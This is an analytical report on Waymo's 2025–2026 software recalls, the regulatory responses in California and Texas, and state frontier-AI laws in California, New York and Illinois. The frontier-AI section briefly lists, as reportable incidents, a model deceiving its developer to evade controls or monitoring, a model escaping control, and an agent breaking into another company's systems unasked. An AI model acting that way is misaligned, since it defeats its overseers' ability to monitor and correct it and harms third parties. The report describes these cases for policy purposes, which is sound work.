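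The timing is consistent with Waymo acting under pressure, although NHTSA had not ordered anything. The Safety Board had also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that Waymo believed its updated cars performed better than people in this situation, but the company still declared a defect.

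### Did the school-bus fix hold?

In its recall report, Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin school district alone had counted 20 violations by 1 December, and Atlanta's schools knew of six. Waymo counted only citations it attributed to one software behaviour, while the districts counted every Waymo car they knew had passed a stopped bus. Some cars may have passed buses for other reasons, in which case fixing that one behaviour could not have solved the whole problem.

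School Bus Fleet reported that five of the first 19 Austin violations came after Waymo reassured the district in a letter of 5 November. These five are the earliest evidence against the fix, but Waymo had only begun installing the software on the day of the letter, so some of those cars may still have been running the old version.

Later incidents are harder to excuse because they happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, is examining cases in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, the first of which came eight weeks after the installation was complete. In the second case, the car passed a bus on a special-needs route.

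On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. Waymo had said every car had the remedy by 17 November 2025, but NHTSA wrote that most of the reported incidents it had identified happened after that date. The agency is also investigating what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

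Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped buses after the company had reported the defect as fixed, but NHTSA's finding does not mean that the fix made the cars worse. The faulty software had been widespread for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, and NHTSA had much longer to collect incidents afterwards, so a lower rate of violations could still produce a higher total.

Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If so, the cars may have improved well before NHTSA opened the query. However, that period includes several weeks when most schools were closed for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and pursues it. The record since March is encouraging, but the number of violations per school bus encountered would be stronger evidence.

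### Waymo and the construction zones

The events behind the June 2026 recall started in Phoenix. One Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

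Those measures did not prevent the next group of incidents. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

Elliot Slade rode through a construction zone in a Waymo during one of the May incidents. He told CBS San Francisco that the car sped up among construction signs and lights and that police chased it. He recalled thinking, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo," according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo gave him three free rides. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported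 no collisions or injuries from any of the 13 events, so Slade's ride fell outside the crash-reporting order.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles, on 12 June. It began updating the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

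In this case the recall came before the software fix, but Waymo had already reduced the immediate danger by taking its cars off freeways more than three weeks before it filed. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the agency's letter acknowledging the recall, lists the freeway limits as an interim measure.

The first version of the report NHTSA published described the fix only as software improvements and additional operational protocols. Waymo gave more detail in an amended version on 2 July. The cars would recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, slow down when they detected they might be in one, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed how it handled planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone by mistake.

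The fix does not appear to have lasted beyond the summer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a new filing with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That is 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. Waymo had more cars by the autumn, so the rate per mile of freeway driving may still have fallen.

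Waymo filed another recall on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports the company as saying that, in unusual circumstances, its cars might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still working on a remedy. By then the California DMV had barred the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo had stopped using freeways in the rest of the country too. The autumn incidents may have had a different technical cause from the spring ones, but the danger to a road crew would have been much the same.

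### A recall after the update

Recall law developed around cars owned by the public. A manufacturer has to find the owners, write to them and persuade them to bring their cars in for repair. Waymo owns all its affected cars and can update them remotely. It therefore stated in its reports that it had no owners or dealers to notify, and in all five of these recalls it began reducing the danger before it filed anything.

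| Date of report | Behaviour | What Waymo had already done |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Driving on past a stopped school bus | Installed the fix on every affected car by 17 November |
| 6 May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on faster roads | Installed an interim remedy on every affected car |
| 12 June 2026 | Driving into freeway construction zones | Restricted freeway driving; software followed from 16 June |
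| 19 November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Stopped freeway driving; software still in development |
| 19 November 2026 | Moving off after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | Finished the update on 6 November |

The flooded-road entry comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The last recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo car had stopped for an officer, lost sight of him behind crossing traffic, and rolled forward into a collision. Waymo began sending out the software update in mid-September and filed the recall six months after the crash.

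A recall does little to remove the immediate danger when the corrected software is already on the cars. None of these filings imposed a fine or required Waymo to take a car off the road. A sceptic could fairly describe the December recall as paperwork, since Waymo had finished the repair three weeks earlier.

The recall report still had some value because it put the cause, the dates and the number of affected cars on the public record, in a document Waymo filed under federal rules. Without it, Waymo could have corrected the software in November 2025 and told the public as little as it liked. Other companies have reason to take care with what they send NHTSA, since Cruise was prosecuted over a false crash report.

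The report also gave NHTSA a specific claim to check, because Waymo had written that every affected car had the remedy by 17 November 2025. The agency could use that date to identify incidents that happened after the reported remedy. Without a recall, NHTSA could still have investigated, but it would have had no formal claim of a completed remedy to test. But nearly a year passed between that date and the recall query, and opening the query did not require Waymo to change anything.

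A company also has considerable influence over how narrowly a defect is defined. Waymo's December recall covered one reason its cars passed school buses, and its June recall covered certain failures in freeway construction zones. If a car later makes a similar mistake for a different reason, the company may be able to say that the original remedy worked and file a new recall. NHTSA can challenge that through a recall query, but only after more incidents.

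These recalls offer little evidence that federal officials judge robotaxis more harshly than other vehicles. Two weeks before NHTSA opened the Waymo query, it opened one into a software remedy for rear-view cameras in Ford Maverick pickups, after five owners had complained of frozen images. Such queries are an ordinary tool, and the immediate effect was similarly limited in both cases. If anything, the rules burden a robotaxi company less than the manufacturers they were written for, which must track down thousands of owners and pay for repairs at a dealer.

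## Waymo in California and Texas: the same cars under different state powers

A federal recall seldom takes a robotaxi off the road, so an authority that wants to stop one quickly usually has to use state law. Waymo has operated under very different state laws in Texas and California. In November 2025 a school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop driving at certain hours. Waymo refused, and no city or state agency had a permit it could revoke. A year later the California DMV removed Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state with a single order.

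### California's partial restrictions

Until 28 April 2026, the DMV's only formal sanction for a driverless-car company that broke its rules was to suspend or revoke a permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a June legislative hearing, found that the department had acted against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. Pony.ai lost its permit in 2021 after a test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The DMV gave the permit back the next year but required a safety driver.

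The DMV had no formal way to deal with smaller problems. After Cruise's fire-truck crash in August 2023, the department did not want to shut the company down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet.

San Francisco had even less control during a power cut on 20 December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. According to the California State Assembly, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one of those calls. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. The DMV had been learning about such stoppages from social media and the news. Under the new rules, companies must report them and answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

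The April rules also let the DMV order the kind of partial restriction it had to negotiate with Cruise. To have a restriction lifted, a company submits data on how it has fixed the problem. The rules do not change the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxi companies, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The rules did less to strengthen traffic enforcement. California's legislature created the police notice of noncompliance in 2024, and officers could start issuing it on 1 July 2026, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and according to the Assembly's paper, they have no clear way to check that the company has forwarded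 it.

A notice also has no set penalty. A human driver who breaks a traffic law pays a fine and can lose their licence after enough violations, but according to the Assembly's paper, it was unclear what the DMV would do to a company that accumulated notices. The DMV can request video and data on the car's speed and braking, so a notice may be more useful as evidence for a later restriction than as a punishment.

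### The incidents of 5 and 6 November

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a manoeuvre in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to pass. Potter describes footage, widely shared on social media, of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

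The DMV issued its order on 11 November, finding that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", where there are workers and equipment. That reason covers what happened on US 101 but not the attempt to pass the police on Interstate 280, which the DMV also cited as an incident.

The case for the order depends heavily on whether the problem was "recurring". Three cars entering one closure on the same day could be a single software error repeated three times. But Waymo's cars had made similar mistakes on 18 May, and the company had since changed its software and returned to the freeways. The DMV therefore had evidence of both a fault and a failed fix.

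The DMV acted on the risk that a car would hit a road worker. It did not cite any injuries, although Waymo's statement that nobody was injured covers only the US 101 incident. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 by 19 November. That total largely reflects Waymo's share of the state's driverless driving, and the DMV did not mention crash totals in its public explanation.

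### What the order stopped

The DMV's freeway restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). If the DMV had restricted only the deployment permit, Waymo could have kept sending driverless cars onto freeways as tests. The company can still test on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel.

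This order is much narrower than the one that shut down Cruise's driverless service in 2023, but it still hurts Waymo's service. Trips that would have used a freeway take longer, which could affect how Waymo's prices compare with those of Uber and Lyft, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, expected the biggest loss to be airport trips. He approved of the order, calling it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" (WFTV, 2026).

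To return to freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations" within the conditions they are designed for. This requires more than fixing the fault that led to the order, and it may be hard to prove that the cars can do it. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who considers automated cars safer than human drivers, told the television station KGO that an automated car can identify everything on the road but many times "can't understand context".

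The DMV has not announced a required mileage, test or deadline. The ban stays if the DMV finds that problems remain or if new information shows a continuing hazard. Cruise faced similarly open-ended conditions in 2023, but Waymo can still earn money on surface streets while it tries to meet its own.

The order became public on 17 November, six days after it took effect. It was still in force when Land Line reported on it around 20 November, and Waymo's recall filing of 19 November described software the company had not finished. Neither the DMV nor Waymo appears to have announced a return to California's freeways since then, so the ban probably still stood at the start of December 2026.

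### The earlier restriction

The DMV said the November incidents happened despite a "prior restriction". The evidence indicates that this was Waymo's own pause in May, not a state order. In the recall report that NHTSA published, Waymo wrote that its Field Safety Committee had restricted freeway driving after the May incidents. According to Curry, the company also said that it had "voluntarily restricted" those operations and told state and federal regulators. The Assembly's paper, written three weeks after the incidents of 18 May, lists no DMV action against Waymo.

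This reading is likely but not certain, because the DMV could have set conditions later without announcing them. If it is right, the department let Waymo manage the first round itself, even though new rules had given the DMV the power to close freeways to the company three weeks before the May incidents. Waymo also chose when to return to freeways. It told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, while MyNewsLA dates the return to late July.

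The DMV imposed the freeway ban six days after the first November incident but almost six months after 18 May, so it was slower to intervene than the November dates suggest. It seems to have been willing to accept a serious failure followed by a voluntary pause and a promised repair, but not a repeat of the failure. It had treated Cruise similarly after the fire-truck crash.

### Freeway rides in other states

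Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides everywhere on the day of the order, as Kelety reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Passengers in Austin had been able to take freeway rides only since September. Waymo called the pause temporary but did not say when it would end.

No other state had ordered Waymo to take its cars off freeways. Waymo said it wanted to evaluate its performance. It would also have struggled to defend keeping its cars on freeways in Phoenix after a California regulator had called the same kind of driving an imminent hazard. A crash with a road worker in Arizona the following week would have badly damaged the company. The California order therefore affected people outside the DMV's authority.

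### The school district's request in Austin

Cameras on Austin Independent School District buses recorded 19 Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses between 19 August 2025, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. That was about 1.5 a week. In a letter to Waymo, the district described a car that drove past a bus moments after a pupil had crossed in front of the car, while the pupil was still in the road.

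The district sent its request on 20 November. It asked Waymo to immediately stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., as Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reported. Those windows total more than eight hours a day and include both rush hours. A lawyer wrote that the district could not let Waymo keep endangering pupils "while it attempts to implement a fix".

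The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said that Waymo had refused to stop driving "despite numerous requests", according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Accounts of the refusal come from the district, but they are consistent with Waymo's later decision to file a recall and keep its service running.

Waymo had some grounds for refusing. It had finished installing its software fix on 17 November, three days before the letter, and all 19 violations happened before that date. It could reasonably have believed that the district was asking it to give up much of its working day over a problem it had just solved.

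On 1 December the district recorded another Waymo passing a bus that was loading pupils. It told Reuters that the software changes had not resolved the issue, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025). By late January 2026 its count had reached 23. It repeated its request that Waymo stop operating during bus hours and said it was exploring "any and all legal recourse" (Education Week, 2026). Four more violations in about two months is a slower rate than before, but the period included the winter holidays.

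### Who could have ordered Waymo to stop?

The school district could ensure that Waymo was ticketed. Under a city ordinance, tickets for passing a stopped school bus are mailed to the car's registered owner, so these went to Waymo LLC. But a ticket punishes a single violation and does not take the car off the road.

Austin could not impose the hours itself, because a 2017 Texas law reserved the regulation of automated vehicles to the state and barred cities from adding their own rules on how those vehicles operate. San Francisco's officials also lacked authority over robotaxi permits, but they could at least complain to the two state agencies that issued them.

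Texas had no such agency in practice. Its legislature had passed an authorisation law, Senate Bill 2807, earlier in 2025, and the law took effect on 1 September, but state agencies first had to write the rules. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles had proposed some in July and sent them to the Texas Regulatory Compliance Division, which reviews draft regulations. The final rules took effect on 27 February 2026. Companies had another 90 days before they needed an authorisation, so the requirement became enforceable on 28 May, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

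The district's letter came 11 weeks after the law took effect and six months before the state could enforce its central requirement. NHTSA had only asked Waymo about the district's hours. The remaining option was to seek an injunction.

### The Texas authorisation law

Companies now need state authorisation to run driverless cars commercially in Texas. The cars must comply with traffic law, have a recording device, and be able to reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, usually by stopping somewhere safe (FOX 26 Houston, *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles*, 2026). Unlike California, Texas does not require tens of thousands of test miles before a company may carry passengers without a driver.

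The law lets the Texas DMV suspend or revoke a company's authorisation if it finds that the company's vehicles endanger the public. When enforcement began, the department opened an online process for public complaints (*Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026), so a school district or a parent can now report a car to the agency that can withdraw the company's authorisation.

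The department said it would review driving that could cause serious bodily injury or death and was unlikely to use that power for anything less, according to The Dallas Express. It uses the Texas Penal Code's definition of "serious bodily injury", which is an injury that creates a substantial risk of death or causes death, permanent disfigurement or lasting loss of function. The department would probably not act against an operator whose robotaxi blocked a junction for an hour.

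A car that drives past a school bus while a child is in the road would probably meet the test, because the test covers what the driving could cause. The Texas DMV could therefore have had grounds to act in November 2025 if the law had been enforceable. It is less clear whether the DMV would have acted. Texas officials have presented the rules as a balance between safety and support for the industry, and a suspension would have stopped a popular service over incidents in which nobody was hurt.

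Texas is still ahead of many states in regulating automated vehicles. Axios reported that bills on the subject had failed in seven other states, including Illinois, Virginia and Washington. A mayor or school district in a state without a permit law might be in the same position as Austin's.

### Comparing the two states

The two cases involve one company and the same family of driving systems, so comparing them avoids some of the differences that complicate a comparison between Waymo and Cruise, though several others remain.

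| | Austin, November 2025 | California, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Hitting a child near a school bus | Hitting a worker in a freeway closure |
| Incidents cited | 19 since August | Four cars in two days, after similar incidents in May |
| Who wanted a stop | A school district | The state DMV |
| What it wanted | No driving for about eight hours on school days | No driverless cars on freeways |
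| Means of forcing it | Tickets, or a lawsuit | A permit restriction |
| Waymo's response | Kept driving | Stopped the same day |

Austin is good evidence that low tolerance for a risk accomplishes little without a suitable power to act on it. Waymo did not stop there, even though the district plainly considered the danger unacceptable. Most people would probably worry at least as much about children beside a bus as about workers in a closed lane, so a lack of concern probably doesn't explain why Waymo stopped elsewhere but not in Austin.

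The Austin dispute shows what happened when a worried school district had no power to stop the cars, but not whether Texas officials would have shared the district's view if they had that power. A school district answers to parents and has little reason to weigh the benefits of robotaxis, while a state agency also has to consider passengers, businesses and other road users.

Politics also helps explain why Texas lacked the power. In 2017, Texas legislators barred cities from regulating automated vehicles, and for eight years they did not require state authorisation. California set up a permit system before it allowed driverless cars on public roads. The states' regulatory powers may therefore differ partly because their legislators were already willing to accept different levels of risk or regulation.

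The year between the cases matters as well. By November 2026 Waymo had recalled its cars over school buses, flooded roads and construction zones, so officials had more reason to doubt its repairs. California's powers had also changed. If its DMV had faced the Austin problem in November 2025, it could not have ordered Waymo off the streets only during school bus hours. It would have had to ask Waymo to cooperate or suspend a permit, a step it had taken against only two companies.

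Waymo does sometimes limit its service without an order, as when it restricted its freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents in April 2026, and again in May. Its greater reluctance in Austin may be partly due to how much service it would have lost. Leaving the freeways made some trips longer, but the district's request would have taken every Waymo in Austin off the road for a third of the day. Whatever powers the state has, a company may volunteer for a measure that causes little disruption and refuse one that causes more.

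California's own history is a better test of how enforcement powers matter, because the agency stays the same. The DMV had to negotiate with Cruise in 2023 to get fewer of its cars on the street, but in 2026 it could order Waymo to keep its driverless cars off freeways. Cruise agreed to a partial cut in 2023, while Waymo refused one in Austin, and only Cruise was dealing with an agency that could suspend its permits if it said no. The companies and their circumstances also differed, so the comparison only suggests that a permit gives an agency leverage even when the agency does not use its formal powers.

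Events in Texas have not yet shown how a state with a new permit power responds when the same danger recurs. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, two months before Texas could enforce its law. When the freeway problem returned in November, Waymo stopped its freeway rides in Austin the same day California acted, which left the Texas DMV with little to decide.

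## American state laws on frontier models: reports and fines

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring frontier model developers to publish safety plans and report certain serious incidents. The state attorney general can sue for fines if a developer fails to do so, but none of the three laws lets an agency suspend a model. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages from the same day.

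Three states can regulate most of the industry because developers offer the same models everywhere. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the result a de facto national standard.

### What California counts as an incident

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places extra duties on large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how they test their models for catastrophic risk and what they do to reduce it.

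The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

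A developer must report a critical safety incident, which can be any of four events.

| Event | Harm needed before the developer must report it |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it, which presumably means harm on the scale in the definition |
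| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

Deception is the only one of these events that a developer must report before anyone suffers harm. A break-in that injured nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, would therefore have to be reported only if it caused more than $1 billion in damage or involved that kind of deception. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition, which also includes stolen weights that lead to property damage of any amount, but the legislature did not apply that definition to the companies' own reports.

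### After California receives a report

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

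The office must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand computer logs, question staff, restrict the model or order a fix. The DMV has nearly all of the equivalent powers over robotaxi operators.

Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law does not provide for an injunction against a model, although the attorney general can still seek one under other laws. It does let an employee who faces retaliation for whistleblowing ask a court for a temporary injunction, which stays in force while the company appeals.

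Under SB 53, a large developer can face a fine for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. The law sets no fine for causing harm, so a developer whose model contributed to a disaster might owe nothing under SB 53 if it had followed its framework and reported on time. It could still face lawsuits under other laws.

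The duty to follow the framework is the closest SB 53 comes to a safety standard, because it makes a company's promises legally binding. But the company writes the framework itself and can weaken it later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that commits to specific limits takes on more legal risk than one that writes in generalities.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty section applies only to large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue would therefore face no fine under SB 53 for failing to report.

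### One trip to hospital

Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, a robotaxi company must file a report within five days if a crash sends one person to hospital for treatment. SB 53 can also require a report after one person's injury, even if the injury doesn't need hospital treatment, so its reporting threshold is not always more than 50 casualties.

The larger difference is that the robotaxi company has to report the crash even if another driver was entirely to blame, while a model developer has to report a single injury only if it resulted from tampering with or theft of the weights, or from a loss of control, which SB 53 does not define. If a criminal injured 20 people using a model's advice, the developer would probably not have to report anything, because the model did what its user wanted, so nobody lost control of it, and the number of victims is below the threshold for a catastrophe.

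A robotaxi crash likely to cause more than $1,000 in property damage goes into a monthly report, while the figure in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is $1 billion, a million times as much.

Some of this difference is reasonable. A car crash happens at a particular time and place, whereas people use frontier models for a great many tasks, and a developer usually cannot know whether someone later got hurt. A duty to report every injury connected with a chatbot would be hard to define and could send the state more irrelevant reports than it could review.

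Low reporting thresholds are useful because small failures are far more common than disasters. NHTSA can look for patterns in minor crashes before a similar fault kills someone. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services could go years without receiving a report, and officials would not know whether models were behaving safely or failing below the reporting threshold.

The public will also learn much less about these incidents than about robotaxi crashes, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The legislature reasoned that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, which is plausible for a report describing how to steal a model. From 2027 the office must produce an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information.

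### New York and Illinois

The final text of New York's RAISE Act, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer decides that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot easily gain time by putting off its own conclusion.

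New York is also creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers will pay for the office. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the office can write rules. The statute allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements, including information that developers would provide after an incident. New York could therefore ask for more than California's short statement without passing a new law.

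New York's RAISE Act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which is somewhat like requiring a permit. However, the statement covers the company's name, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the law does not mention safety as a reason to reject one. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. The state's attorney general might try to enforce the ban in court under another law, but the RAISE Act provides only for monetary penalties.

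Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The act follows the other two laws on definitions and fines and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency rules, including the developer's own framework.

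Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees this as a shift from companies describing how they manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work. The audit should make it easier to catch a developer that ignores its own framework, but it is less suited to catching one whose framework is too weak, because it mainly tests compliance. State officials may also see only a redacted version of the auditor's report.

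| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
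| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| Power to suspend a model | None | None | None |

At the signing of the Illinois law, State Representative Daniel Didech compared it to the safeguards governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald. The comparison is only partly accurate, because car safety law requires manufacturers to fix dangerous defects and none of the three state laws has an equivalent requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill.

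### Thirteen minutes of revenue

A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $76,000 a minute. A $1 million fine would equal about 13 minutes of its revenue, and the $3 million maximum for a later violation in New York or Illinois would equal about 39 minutes. New York's fine of $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement would equal less than one second of revenue per day.

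The fine would hurt a smaller company more. For a developer with annual revenue just above $500 million, $1 million equals about 17 and a half hours of revenue. A company could also commit several violations, for example by failing to report three separate incidents.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is not especially low compared with the federal penalty for failing to report a crash. At NHTSA's 2025 rate of $27,874 a day, a robotaxi company would have to withhold a report for 36 days before it owed that much. But suspension hurt Cruise far more than its fines did, and a developer that violates SB 53 risks only a fine.

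A fine can still matter because the lawsuit brings bad publicity, and an admission that a company lied about catastrophic risk could help plaintiffs in other cases. Staffing in the attorney general's office will affect how likely such a lawsuit is. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

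### The powers that lawmakers dropped

California nearly enacted a law with stronger powers. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed the attorney general to ask a court for an injunction.

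An early version of the California Legislature's *SB1047* (2024), as it stood in April of that year, went further by proposing a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, published summaries of its findings and charged fees. Its main task was to review certifications, so it would not have been the equivalent of the DMV for AI, but it would have given California specialist staff before the first serious incident.

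Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was high-risk. He wrote that any framework had to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

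His objection about size does not fully explain his decisions, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to very large models and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. He may have thought a narrow focus acceptable in a reporting law but not in one that could block a release. Or the burden on developers may have mattered more to him than the message suggests.

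After the veto, Newsom convened the working group whose report became the basis for SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The bill then became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An earlier version included yearly independent audits from 2030, a date the committee chose to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law omits them. A later analysis for the California Legislature lists other changes, including a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of whistleblower protection for contractors.

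New York followed a similar course. The bill its legislature first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

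That version also had a much broader reporting duty. A developer would have had to report unauthorised use of a model, a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The duty would have applied even if nobody had been hurt. An AI agent that broke into another company's systems unasked could well have met this test.

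Governor Kathy Hochul pushed hard for lower penalties, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). She signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amendment she signed in March 2026 replaced its text before it took effect. The amendment removed the deployment ban, the injunction and the broader list of incidents. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the new fines and revenue threshold bring the law closer to California's SB 53.

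In the exchange, New York also gained a dedicated office with rulemaking powers and fees to fund it, neither of which was in the first version. The office's staff cannot stop a model now, but if New York later decides to give an agency authority over models, it will already have staff who know the companies.

These histories help explain why regulators lack some powers over frontier models that they have over robotaxis. Legislatures in two of the largest states voted for such powers, and governors rejected them or negotiated them away, so their absence is not simply an oversight. The governors may still have considered the risks serious but doubted that these bills were a good way to reduce them.

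### Should reporting come first?

The best argument for starting with reports is that nobody yet knows what a good safety standard for frontier models would contain. If a legislature writes detailed rules too early, it may require tests that do not predict danger, and companies will spend money passing them. The rules may also be hard to remove once firms and auditors have built their businesses around them. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* traces SB 53 to a state policy blueprint that favoured gathering evidence and standardising disclosure over prescriptive controls.

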